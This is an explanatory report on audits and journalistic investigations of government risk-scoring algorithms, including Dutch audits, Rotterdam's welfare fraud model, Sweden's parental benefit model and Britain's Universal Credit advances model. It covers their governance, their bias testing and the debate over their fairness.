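Anyone who can change a pension algorithm's code can change who gets a pension. The auditors therefore expect an organisation to restrict that power to a few people, test each change before it takes effect, log who made it, and be able to reverse it if it harms people. When they asked about such measures, organisations too often pointed to general IT safeguards that did not specifically protect the algorithm. The auditors did not report that anyone had tampered with the algorithms. They had been finding weak IT controls across the Dutch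 government for years before this audit.

At one of the three, the Enterprise Agency, the auditors also examined how the algorithm was used in daily work. The risk model compared applications for financial support from businesses that had lost revenue because of coronavirus measures with other government data, such as their tax returns. If the amount was low and nothing pointed to misuse, the model approved the application and the business was paid within five days. Otherwise, an official reviewed the whole application, with a note from the model on what seemed incomplete or contradictory. Applications from businesses that had previously misused the scheme always went to an official, and only an official could reject an application.

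This arrangement protected applicants from automatic rejection, and most were paid quickly. But the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they were granted. It used past experience to improve new versions of the model, yet could not say whether the model and the officials were approving and rejecting the right applications.

Organisations that process large numbers of cases also often took the absence of error messages to mean that everything was working, although a case can disappear without triggering one. Many organisations had set a clear purpose for their algorithm at the start but rarely reassessed the risks later. They did better on privacy, where seven of the nine had carried out an impact assessment. People who received an automated decision also got an explanation of it, usually by letter, and could object.

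### The state secretary and the audited bodies disagree

Alexandra van Huffelen (2022), the state secretary for digitalisation, considered the verdict serious and promised to discuss the framework, the risk assessments and the checks for bias with each organisation. Because repairs would take time, she asked the ministries to have their chief information officers and privacy officers examine whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms that had failed the audit. She was satisfied from their assessments that the organisations had the risks sufficiently under control for the time being, and all six stayed in use.

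That decision may have been right in each case. An agency can tolerate a gap in its access logs for some months if the alternative is unpaid pensions. But the officers who gave the reassurance worked in the departments responsible for the algorithms, and they gave it in the few weeks before the audit came out. It is hard to see how anyone could have judged the photo checker's risk of bias without information that its owner did not have.

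Several audited bodies rejected some or all of the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit replied that its requirements came from existing laws, guidelines and standards, with the IT controls drawn from an international security standard and the Dutch government's own security rules. It called the replies from the police and the Directorate-General for Migration worrying and suggested that the responsible minister tell both to deal with the risks. In its English announcement, the court noted that the two seemed to be at odds with the state secretary, who had accepted the need for repairs.

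### What it costs to switch an algorithm off

The auditors also described two algorithms they had wanted to examine but that were no longer running. One was the benefits department's risk model, in use since April 2013. It ranked applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials checked as many from the top as they had time for. The department stopped using it in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. The Dutch data protection authority had found the use of nationality in the model unlawful and discriminatory.

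The other was a Social Insurance Bank pilot to detect misuse of personal care budgets, which people use to buy their own care. The results were promising, but a national version needed a change in the law, and the minister halted the project. By early 2022 the government had still not decided whether to propose that change. Meanwhile, the bodies that grant the budgets had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of misuse.

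The auditors argued that in both cases, checks without the algorithm take more staff or catch less. They did not quantify this loss. Their argument matters most when an algorithm's faults can be repaired and the agency can weigh a temporary risk against what it would lose by stopping. The same argument could not have justified keeping a model that used nationality unlawfully.

### The 2024 survey

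Auditing nine algorithms revealed little about how much AI the Dutch government was using. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Algemene Rekenkamer asked 70 government organisations to list every AI system they used, were trying out or had tried in the previous five years. It counted only systems that derive their instructions from data, which excludes most of the algorithms from the 2022 audit. All 70 organisations replied. The Rekenkamer did not verify the answers, so the figures show what the organisations knew, or were willing to report, about their AI use.

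The organisations listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status. Most organisations used three systems or fewer. The police reported the most, with 23. About a third of all systems affected people or businesses directly, for example by predicting which companies an inspector should visit. The food safety authority was experimenting with a model to predict fraudulent shipments of manure.

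Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5%, were in the government's public register of algorithms. The 433 included experiments and discontinued systems, and not every system has to be registered. But even if all 22 were in use, the register would have covered only 18% of the 120 systems in use.

The organisations did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use were performing as expected. One reason, according to the English summary by the Netherlands Court of Audit, is that some organisations had never set goals for them. The organisations were more certain about systems they had dropped, saying 58% of those had performed as expected or better. They had dropped some because they lacked the staff to develop them further.

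Of the 287 systems in the survey that were in use or being tried out, 132 had a risk assessment, 81 had none, and for the other 74 the organisation did not know. Some organisations explained that an experiment was at too early a stage for an assessment, which is reasonable as long as they do one before the system affects people. About a third of the systems that the organisations themselves considered high-risk had no assessment. The existing assessments were hard to compare because they ranged from full human rights assessments to short checklists that organisations had made themselves.

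The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sorts systems by risk and sets the strictest requirements for high-risk systems. The organisations classed 155 of the 287 systems as minimal-risk, 60 as limited-risk and 30 as high-risk, and were unsure about 42. The Algemene Rekenkamer pointed out that they had an incentive to choose a low category because it spares them work. It did not check the classifications and gave no example of a misclassified system. The incentive is still strong where the same organisation builds, classifies and uses a system, and organisations had developed 115 of the 287 entirely themselves.

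They had bought another 83, or 29%. One organisation worried that it might acquire AI without noticing, because suppliers increasingly build it into ordinary software. An agency that does not know it has an AI system cannot list it in a register or negotiate terms for checking it.

### iTrechter, a police system that watches the motorways

The auditors returned to individual algorithms in their annual reports on the ministries. In May 2026, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) included an audit of iTrechter, a police system. It searches data from sensors, such as number-plate cameras, for patterns that may point to crime. Each pattern is called a profile, and a match is called a hit.

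The auditors looked at how one police team uses iTrechter on motorways and other main transport routes. When the system reports a hit, officers decide from experience whether to follow it up. After a single hit, they must observe further suspicious behaviour before they can use their powers.

The auditors tested 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each profile before the police use it, and no profile may run for more than a year. The team often discusses its profiles with the people who build them, so it corrects mistakes quickly. The police did better than in 2022, but this result is for a different system and does not show that they have repaired CAS.

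The police had not carried out the privacy impact assessment that the law requires for processing personal data on this scale. The prosecutor's approval partly makes up for this, because the police must explain the purpose of every profile. But the auditors told members of parliament that in about half of the profiles examined, the police had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026).

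The auditors also told parliament that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. The police reduce the risk of direct discrimination, such as a profile that selects drivers by their origin, by giving objective grounds for the characteristics they use. Indirect discrimination occurs when a criterion that looks neutral mainly affects one group without good reason. For example, a profile for cars that cross the border several times a week at night might catch drug couriers, but also night-shift workers who live on the other side. When the police notice that a profile affects such a group, they try to make it more precise, but the procedure for approving profiles does not cover this risk, so any correction depends on someone noticing the problem.

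Problems are difficult to notice because the police do not record what the hits on this team's profiles lead to. The Algemene Rekenkamer could not establish how many hits officers followed up, or how many of those produced a result. Without these figures, nobody can calculate the system's hit rate or compare it between groups of drivers. The police call iTrechter very valuable, and it may be, but they have no numbers for this team's work to support the claim.

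The software is also old. The police have intended to replace it for five years but have not managed to, and in the worst case it could fail beyond repair. Its age is one reason the police could not always show the auditors that it was secure. The auditors did not test the cameras, so their findings do not cover how often a camera misreads a number plate.

### Customs profiles with hardly any hits

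Dutch customs officers check whether exporters have the necessary permits for strategic goods, which include weapons and products with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips. They cannot open every shipment, so customs runs each declaration through thousands of risk profiles, hundreds of them for strategic goods. The profiles are simple rules based on details such as the type of product and the countries of the sender and receiver. Staff write the rules, which do not learn from data.

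The auditors examined a few of these profiles for the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026). Some had produced no hits or only one in all of 2024. Another was set up wrongly, which caused all but one of its hits, and the remaining hit turned up nothing. One profile had 31 hits, some of which customs said were justified.

Customs could not show whether a hit on a profile had led to a check or what the inspectors had found. Under its own procedure, staff must evaluate profiles by the results of the checks, but in the evaluations that the auditors saw, they had mainly counted hits and checks. By the number of checks, the service did well in 2024, carrying out 500 more on strategic goods than it had agreed to. These counts do not show whether a profile is useful, since one with few hits may still be worthwhile if it stops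 one shipment of missile parts in five years.

Officers also choose some shipments themselves, without a profile. If customs recorded the results of both kinds of check, it could begin to see whether the profiles do better than an experienced officer.

Customs met none of the framework's standards for IT controls. An unauthorised person might get into the system and alter a profile, and nobody could find out afterwards who had done it or when. The auditors rated the privacy risks as lower than for other selection algorithms because the profiles target goods. But data about a one-person business are personal data, and customs did not know how many such businesses it was checking.

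Customs also leaves much of its IT to the tax administration, which is part of the same ministry. The two have a formal agreement, but the auditors found few details of how it works in practice, and the documents were incomplete or out of date. Customs could not show what the tax administration did to protect its systems.

The same report follows up on the benefits department. A year earlier, the auditors had asked the minister to better control the risks of another of the department's algorithms, called "personal guidance". The department has since drawn up a plan to improve its IT and meet the privacy requirements, and the auditors expect the work to take several more years.

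## Welfare fraud scoring in Rotterdam and Sweden

The Dutch national auditors rated how well agencies controlled their algorithms, but did not measure how the algorithms treated different groups of people. Journalists later measured this for two models, one in Rotterdam and one in Sweden, that officials used to decide which people on benefits to check. Public overseers had already criticised both models.

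### How Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients and re-examines some of them each year to see whether they still receive the right amount. Between 2017 and 2021, it used a risk-scoring model developed with the consulting firm Accenture to choose some of the people to re-examine. The model gave every recipient a score between 0 and 1, and the city typically called in the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores.

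Gemeente Rotterdam's draft *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018) describes how the project team trained the model on past investigations, going back to 2007. The software looked for patterns that distinguished cases where an investigation had led the city to reclaim money, or to change or end the benefit, from the rest. The team ignored intent because the records did not always show it. Someone who had misread a form therefore counted the same as someone who had committed fraud, and the model predicted overpayment, although the project's name means "benefit fraud analytics".

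Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that later obtained the model, found that the version in use in 2020 and 2021 had 315 inputs. They included age, gender, marital status, neighbourhood, about 20 variables on language, and case workers' comments on a person's appearance. The model consists of 500 small decision trees, each with up to nine questions, and each tree corrects errors made by the ones before it. The score combines the results of all 500 trees.

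Such a model can easily learn from information it should not use. An early version rated people who lived outside Rotterdam, such as in Breda or Suriname, as high risk. Investigators had entered those addresses only after discovering them, so the model was using the results of investigations to predict the same results. The team then wrote a script, called Tardis, to reconstruct what the city had known just before each investigation.

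### A trial with a control group

In 2017, Rotterdam tried the model on current welfare recipients. The city investigated 151 people chosen at random from the 1,000 with the highest scores and 101 chosen at random from all recipients, without telling investigators which group each person was in.

The hit rate was 40.4% among the high scorers and 30.7% in the control group. If the model had no effect, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the trial did not establish that the model improved the hit rate. The evidence was stronger for the most serious outcome. The city ended the benefits of 22.5% of the high scorers and 8.9% of the control group, a difference that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. The team concluded that the model worked and estimated that it could save about €2 million a year.

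The team also found that all the high scorers were already in the city's fraud records, compared with 31% of the control group, though an entry could be just a report about someone. It warned that the model might reinforce itself by sending investigators back to the same people. The most important inputs mainly reflected how much contact a person had with the city, such as appointments and letters, and the team asked whether people with more contact were more likely to break the rules or just more likely to get caught. High scorers also left welfare for work or study more often than the control group (8% against 3%), so the city risked investigating people who would soon stop needing welfare.

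### What the city's auditors found

The Rotterdam Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) examined how the city governed its algorithms, using the welfare model as its case study. In *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), published in April 2021, the auditors reported that the city had no complete list of its algorithms and nobody with overall responsibility for them. Nobody could trace how the city had settled ethical questions about the welfare model, and recipients could not find out what part the model had played in their invitation to a re-examination. In a letter to the city council, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) pointed out that the auditors had found no documentation of how the model worked. Three years earlier, the project team had planned a technical description that staff would update whenever they retrained the model.

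The auditors' concern about bias centred on proxy variables, which stand in for other variables because the two tend to go together. They named low literacy and fluency in Dutch as examples. A model that leaves out ethnicity can still sort people by origin if it includes how well they speak Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people as high-risk based on language to be indirect discrimination based on origin.

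Rekenkamer Rotterdam concluded that the model might produce biased outcomes and that the city had done too little to prevent this. Its summary gives no estimate of how large any bias was.

Rotterdam's internal auditors had examined the model at the city's request before the Court of Audit did, and they were less critical. They found that its developers had thought carefully about preventing bias. A state secretary reported this finding to parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2021) and gave an assurance that the inputs contained no protected characteristics such as nationality. But the model used gender and marital status, which Dutch equal treatment law also protects.

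The city accepted all six of the Court of Audit's recommendations. In July 2021, it set out plans to hire an algorithm expert and form an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021). It stopped using the model that year, a decision that a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund links to the audit. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found bias and that it had changed the inputs four times without eliminating it. In 2023, the city paused work on a successor. The auditors have since examined the city's algorithms again, and Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI* describes their second report as considerably milder.

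### How journalists tested the model

Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published their own tests of the model in 2023. They had asked governments across Europe for comparable systems, and of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam provided a working model. Getting it took nearly two years. The city first released the code, the list of inputs and its performance reports, and eventually the model itself.

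Rotterdam refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent the journalists charts of each variable instead. The chart file also contained the actual records, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had included them by mistake and later asked the journalists to delete the data. They decided that the public interest justified keeping it until they published.

They made two kinds of comparison. In one, they scored people using their unaltered records and counted how many in each group scored above the threshold for the top 10%. This shows which groups the model flags more often, but not why. If the women in the data were younger than the men, for instance, age might explain their higher scores.

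In the other test, they made two copies of the dataset, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the second, and left all other inputs unchanged. Each person then had two scores that could differ only because of gender.

When the journalists changed only gender, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. Parents were 1.7 times as common among the highest scores as in the data overall, but when the journalists changed only parenthood, the figure for people with one child fell to 1.09. Most of that gap therefore came from other traits parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. Dutch proficiency had a larger effect. When they changed all the variables for it together, the model flagged people with poor Dutch 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch.

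The effects of different characteristics also added up. When the journalists gave everyone in the data the traits of a migrant mother, the system rated more than 26% of them high-risk, over five times the share when they gave everyone the traits of a single Dutch man.

Some of the people created this way would be very unusual in real life, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial data with similar patterns and got mostly similar results.

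The gender result does not show that the city called in more women than men. In the 2017 trial, which used an earlier version of the model, women made up 44% of the high scorers and 53% of all recipients. When the journalists ran the later version on the real training records, women were over-represented among the highest scores. On the artificial data, it flagged men slightly more often because of other characteristics, although being a woman still raised a person's score.

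The journalists did not have the results of the investigations, so they could not run an outcome test, which compares hit rates between groups. They showed which characteristics the model penalised, but could not say whether the penalties matched real differences in overpayment. If the city does overpay parents more often, for example, a model that finds overpayments will flag more parents.

According to the city's figures, the model as a whole was 50% more accurate than random selection. Random checks found something wrong in about 21% of cases, so a 50% improvement would raise that to only about 32%, leaving roughly two in three flagged people with nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's performance graph, called it "essentially random guessing", which seems harsh given the improvement, even with that many people wrongly flagged.

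The city could have run some of these tests itself. Its code included a script to check whether any gender, age group, district or relationship status was over-represented among the highest scores, but the city told the journalists that it had not used the script. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* states that the French social security agency CNAF also confirmed it had never audited its own model for bias.

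### How training data can create a bias

Like the Dutch police's crime records, Rotterdam's training data partly reflected where officials had looked. The city had checked some people in the data because of anonymous tips, others as part of themed checks, such as one on all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, and others because they were drawn at random.

Lighthouse Reports considered it very likely that the way Rotterdam selected people for investigation had distorted its model's training data, but could not establish which groups this had affected. For example, suppose a city overpays 20% of men and 20% of women. Investigators find most of their female cases through tips, half of which are correct, and most of their male cases through neighbourhood checks, which find an overpayment 20% of the time. The records will then show overpayments for about 50% of the women investigated and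 20% of the men, and a model trained on them will rate women as the greater risk.

The records also contained too few young people. Recipients under 27 made up almost 7% of the city's total, so a representative set of this size would have included about 880 of them, but the actual records included 52. Age was nevertheless by far the most important input, and the model gave younger people higher scores.

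Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam could have found the model's biases before using it by examining its categories. This is convincing for language, since anyone reading the list of inputs would have seen the 20 or so language variables. But the list could not have shown how heavily the model weighted them, or that being a woman would raise a person's score.

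### The case for scoring

Rotterdam had to choose people for re-examination somehow, and its other methods also led to many interviews that found nothing. Gemeente Rotterdam compared the 2017 trial with earlier selections:

| How the city chose people | Number investigated | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| High scores in the model | 151 | 40.4% |
| Random control group in the same trial | 101 | 30.7% |
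| Earlier random sample | 771 | 24.3% |
| Men living alone | 3,957 | 27.2% |
| Men living in someone else's household | 2,401 | 25.8% |
| Women living in someone else's household | 1,013 | 25.0% |

The profiles based on living arrangements performed barely better than the earlier random sample. They also explicitly selected people by sex, and only 18.5% of the people investigated through them were women. Staff drew up the lists by filtering spreadsheets by hand, and the project team could not reproduce their criteria. A model at least applies the same calculation to everyone, and outsiders can test it if they get access. The comparison of results is rough because the groups come from different investigations. The model's lead is only ten percentage points against the control group in the same trial, which is the fairest benchmark.

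City officials also argued that the model did little harm. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), the city executive's reply to a councillor, described a re-examination as a periodic conversation that followed the same procedure whether the model or a random draw had selected the person. It said that fraud investigations were separate and always started from a specific report or signal. The city told Lighthouse Reports that finding errors early spares people larger repayments later. But the journalists reported that some referrals had led to home visits, and that small errors had cost people part or all of their benefits. The model concentrated that risk on particular groups instead of spreading it evenly, as a random draw would.

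The city had also defended scoring by saying it meant fewer checks on everyone else. FNV and Platform Burgerrechten replied that a lighter burden on other people does not make up for prejudice against one group. They added that risk profiling in social security mostly finds mistakes, and that the city should help people who read poorly with their paperwork. This proposal makes sense even if the model was accurate and these people do make more mistakes on forms, because the city could use a high score as a reason to offer help.

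### Sick children and suspected parents in Sweden

Försäkringskassan, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, pays a benefit to parents who stay home from work with a sick child. The payments total just over six billion kronor a year, according to its *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2018). The agency used a machine learning model to flag applicants for fraud investigations.

In 2018, the Inspectorate for Social Security, a government body that oversees Sweden's welfare agency, concluded that the agency's model did not ensure equal treatment (BABL AI, *Swedish Welfare Agency’s AI System Faces Accusations of Discrimination and Bias*). Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that the agency kept using machine learning to select people despite objections from regulators and its own data protection officer.

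When the journalists, now working with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, asked the agency for data, it refused. They went to court twice and eventually obtained figures on thousands of applicants the model had flagged, including their demographic characteristics and the results of the investigations. According to Amnesty International USA, this was possible only because the Inspectorate had earlier requested the same data.

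The figures were group totals, and the journalists tested them against six standard measures of fairness. Computer Weekly names three of these measures. Demographic parity means the model flags the same share of each group. Predictive parity means the hit rate is the same for each group. The false positive rate is the share of people with correct claims whom the model flags.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In an invented case, two groups have 1,000 applicants each, with 100 wrong claims in group A and 200 in group B:

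| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged applicants with wrong claims | 50 | 100 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 10% | 20% |
| Share of applicants with correct claims flagged | 50 ÷ 900 = 5.6% | 100 ÷ 800 = 12.5% |

The agency could defend this model by pointing to the equal hit rates, but an honest applicant in group B could object that the model flags honest applicants in their group at more than twice the rate of honest applicants in group A.

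The journalists concluded that the Swedish model discriminated against women, migrants, people with low incomes and people without a university education. Because they had the results of the investigations, they could check whether the model's flags were equally accurate for each group, which had been impossible in Rotterdam. But they did not have the model, so they could not change one characteristic at a time to see what raised a person's score.

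The Inspectorate had requested the same data and reached a similar conclusion six years before the journalists published theirs, but the agency kept using the model. Sweden's data protection authority began to intervene in June 2025, after the journalists' investigation, and the agency then suspended the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. Rotterdam stopped using its model in the year of the audit, before any outsider had measured its bias.

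Rotterdam's auditors could probably have compared the model's hit rates between groups themselves. Gemeente Rotterdam wrote in 2023 that it had been completely transparent about the model with both the Court of Audit and the journalists. Auditors can also usually see personal data that a city may withhold from the press, so they were better placed than the journalists to make this comparison.

An agency's checks can still be unfair after it stops using a model. In *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, reported signs of ethnic discrimination in several agencies' decisions about support, checks and interventions. It concluded that the state's work to prevent such discrimination was not effective.

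## Britain's model for flagging benefit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance, a loan to live on until their first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. It uses a machine learning model to flag the requests most likely to be fraudulent. The department published its own comparison of how the model treats different groups after auditors and MPs had pressed it for years, whereas journalists had to go to court for figures on Sweden's model.

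### From request to decision

In 2020, the National Audit Office reported that fraudsters had exploited the online application for advances. According to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, it estimated that there were about 100,000 suspect claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. Before it had the model, the department required claimants to attend an appointment in person, where staff checked their circumstances before paying.

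The model learned from past requests and their outcomes which features of a claim tend to go with fraud. For each new request, the Universal Credit system sends the claim's details to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. Requests above a set threshold go to a caseworker, and payment is held until the caseworker has dealt with them. The Department for Work and Pensions withholds most technical details, including the model's architecture and training data, from *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its entry in the government's register of algorithms.

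The caseworker reviews the claim and the evidence, may ask for more, and approves or refuses the advance. A claimant who is refused can appeal or apply again, and the refusal does not automatically end the underlying claim for Universal Credit. Caseworkers do not see the model's score or know that a model sent them the case. The department also mixes in randomly chosen requests, so caseworkers cannot safely assume that every case in the queue is suspicious.

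The results of these reviews go back into the model's training data, so if caseworkers are too strict with one group, the model can learn to flag more people in that group.

### Questions in the annual accounts

The National Audit Office audits the department's accounts every year. Since 1988–89, its head has always qualified the audit opinion, approving the accounts except on a stated point, because the department pays out too much money through fraud and error. The office usually explains the problem in a report published with the accounts. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, can then question the department's top official. The model has come up repeatedly in this process.

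In 2022, the committee got the department to promise that it would report to Parliament each year on how its data analytics affected vulnerable claimants and people with protected characteristics, the traits such as age, sex and race on which British law forbids discrimination. The National Audit Office checked on progress a year later. Its *Report on Accounts* (2023) described the department's governance of machine learning as tight but its ability to test for unfairness as limited. The department had tested its analytics before launch for effects by age, gender and pregnancy. The results were largely inconclusive, with some evidence that some of the models selected too many older people.

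The department explained that claimants over 25 get a higher rate of benefit, so fraudsters have a reason to claim to be over 25. It also told the auditors that it repeated the analysis every week and had found no further statistically significant differences.

The auditors recommended that the department regularly publish summaries of its bias assessments and of any effect on customer service, such as late first payments. They described the model using governance documents and what the department told them, and did not run it or calculate hit rates themselves.

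The Public Accounts Committee's *The Department for Work & Pensions Annual Report and Accounts 2022–23* has a separate section on machine learning. The department's next annual report, published in July 2024, left out the promised analysis and described the safeguards only in general terms. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, complained about the omission in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

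The charity had more success with a freedom of information request, through which it obtained an internal analysis dated February 2024. The Guardian reported on the analysis in December 2024. The department had found that the model wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others, but the released version did not identify the groups. By then the department had been assuring auditors about its weekly checks for over a year. The weekly checks may have missed the differences because a week's requests make a much smaller sample than a year's.

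### The outcome test of 2025

The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), finally gave figures by group. It covers requests the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. If a claimant had made several, the analysts kept one at random.

They first calculated the share of each group's requests that the model had flagged, then the share of those flagged requests that caseworkers had refused, which is the hit rate. They divided each group's figures by those of a comparison group, the largest one in each category. A 2 in the first column of figures below means that the model flagged the group's requests twice as often as the comparison group's.

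| Group | Comparison group | Rate of flagging | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

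All the differences are statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. The department also applied a rule of thumb that only ratios below 0.80 or above 1.25 are large enough to matter. The figure for people over 65 deserves little weight because they made up only 0.1% of the data and can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, for instance through a younger partner.

The department published only ratios, so a worked example needs invented starting numbers. Suppose each age group makes 10,000 requests. The model flags 100 from people aged 35 to 44, and caseworkers refuse 20 of these, a hit rate of 20%. For people aged 55 to 65, the published ratios then give:

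Flagged: 100 × 2.80 = 280

Hit rate: 20% × 0.58 = 11.6%

Refused: 280 × 11.6% ≈ 32

Caseworkers would approve the other 248 after a review, compared with 80 in the younger group, so about three times as many older people would have a valid request delayed. The exact ratio depends on the hypothetical hit rate, but it can't fall below 2.8, because the older group has more flags and a smaller share of them end in refusal.

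These results also undermine the department's 2023 explanation. If the model flagged older people because fraudsters were posing as them, caseworkers should have refused more of the flagged requests, not fewer.

### How the department read its own figures

The department called a result good if both ratios pointed in the same direction. By this standard, the model did well on people under 35, who had more flags and a higher hit rate. It also did well on couples and people with an illness, who had fewer flags and a lower hit rate. It did badly on people over 44 and on non-UK nationals.

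This differs from how an outcome test normally works, because a hit rate covers only the people already flagged. If one group contains more fraud and the model applies the same standard to everyone, it will flag more of that group, and the hit rates may well be equal. The results for non-UK nationals show this pattern, but the department counted it against the model.

The department made the opposite mistake with couples. Caseworkers refused flagged couples only about a quarter as often as flagged single people, which suggests that the model flags couples on much weaker grounds. With the same invented numbers as before, the model would flag 83 couples and caseworkers would refuse four, so 79 couples with sound requests would be delayed, compared with 80 single people. The department recorded this similarity as a sign that the model was working effectively.

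People who reported an illness also had a low hit rate, but the model flagged so few of them that they were less likely than others to face a needless review. Whether that is fair depends on whether one cares more about the grounds for each flag or about how many honest people in each group are flagged.

The auditors largely adopted the department's interpretation. The National Audit Office wrote in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the announcement of its October 2025 report on benefit overpayments, that the model had "over referred" older claimants and non-UK nationals. It did not mention couples or people with an illness.

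### What the gaps leave open

A low hit rate for a group is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the model applies a lower threshold to that group. Suppose the model flags every request with at least a 10% risk of fraud. Among single people, half of the flagged requests have a 10% risk and the other half are blatant fakes with a 90% risk, so the hit rate is 50%. All the flagged couples have a 15% risk, so their hit rate is 15%. Both groups face the same threshold, and the gap comes entirely from the fakes. Something like this could explain the real figure if people who invent a claimant usually invent a single one, but the department has not published the scores needed to check this.

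An equal hit rate doesn't show that the model is unbiased either. The department counts a flag as correct if a caseworker refused the advance, and caseworkers can be wrong. If they refuse non-UK nationals more readily, perhaps because foreign documents are harder to check, the hit rate for that group could look as high as everyone else's even if fewer of those flagged are dishonest.

The test also leaves out the fraud that the model misses. Caseworkers review a random sample of low-risk requests, so the department has some information about missed fraud, but the assessment does not break it down by group. The analysts did not look at combinations of characteristics either, so a gap between groups may partly reflect a different characteristic. For example, if non-UK claimants differ in age from British ones, some of the gap between them may be due to age.

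### Eight characteristics without a test

British equality law protects nine characteristics, and the department tested only age, which it can calculate from the date of birth on the claim. It had no usable data on the other eight: race, sex, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. The figures on nationality, couples and illness cannot substitute for data on any of these. For instance, many people who report an illness are not disabled in the legal sense, and many couples are not married.

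Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about their background when they apply. The department analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the relevant people have given an answer other than "prefer not to say", and the response rate among people flagged by the model was below that. This caution is sound because, if those who answer differ from those who do not, the comparison could show a bias that does not exist or hide one that does. This may be a particular problem among flagged requests, since someone making a fraudulent claim has little reason to fill in an optional form truthfully.

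Even so, the department has known about the problem since at least 2023. It told the auditors that year that claimants were skipping the questions and that, for security reasons, it kept some personal data separate from its fraud analytics. It planned to combine the data soon and test more characteristics. Two years later, it published results for fewer protected characteristics than it had tested before launch.

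Trendall reports that Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee the department may have created systems "untestable for discrimination" while using the lack of data as an excuse. "Untestable" overstates the problem, because the department could encourage more people to answer or survey a sample of flagged claimants, and analysts can estimate bias without individual answers. But the criticism is fair in that the department concluded there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" when it had no results on race, sex or disability.

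### What the model saves

The National Audit Office estimates that the model has saved £4.4 million since May 2022. Schofield (2025), the department's top official, gave a similar figure of less than £5 million over three years in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to the committee's chair. Caseworkers had refused about 7,000 requests that the model flagged. The savings work out at roughly £600 to £700 per refusal and about £1.5 million a year, or 0.2% of what the department pays in advances. Trendall asked whether the model had saved more than it cost, and the department did not say.

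The department also says the model helped cut advances fraud by more than half. It estimates this fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and zero to £60 million in 2024–25. The ranges overlap, and Schofield acknowledged that the department has no random checks designed to measure fraud in advances and infers it from wider statistics. If fraud did fall by tens of millions, £1.5 million a year can explain only a small part of that, unless the model also deters people from attempting fraud. Schofield attributed the larger fall to all the department's controls together.

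The comparison with random selection is more favourable. Caseworkers found fraud 2.9 times as often in requests flagged by the model as in a control sample. In Rotterdam's trial, the city's welfare model beat its control group by only about a third. But the British department did not publish the hit rates behind its 2.9 ratio. The ratio would be the same whether caseworkers found fraud in 2.9% of flagged requests and 1% of the control sample, or in 58% and 20%. In the first case, about 97 of every 100 flagged people would have done nothing wrong.

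The description of the control sample is also unclear. The department wrote that it combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half of the sample had been high-risk requests, the model could not have done more than twice as well as the sample. For example, if the hit rate were 30% among high-risk requests and zero among the others, the sample's hit rate would be 15%. The department therefore presumably took the same fraction of each kind, or adjusted the results afterwards.

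### The case for keeping it, and the reply

The department decided to keep the model and retrain it. It argued that it could not ignore fraud, and that demanding full evidence from everyone before paying an advance would burden every honest claimant. A model that directs caseworkers to the riskiest requests spares most people that burden. Among flagged requests that caseworkers approved, the median delay was one day, the same as for requests delayed by other fraud checks.

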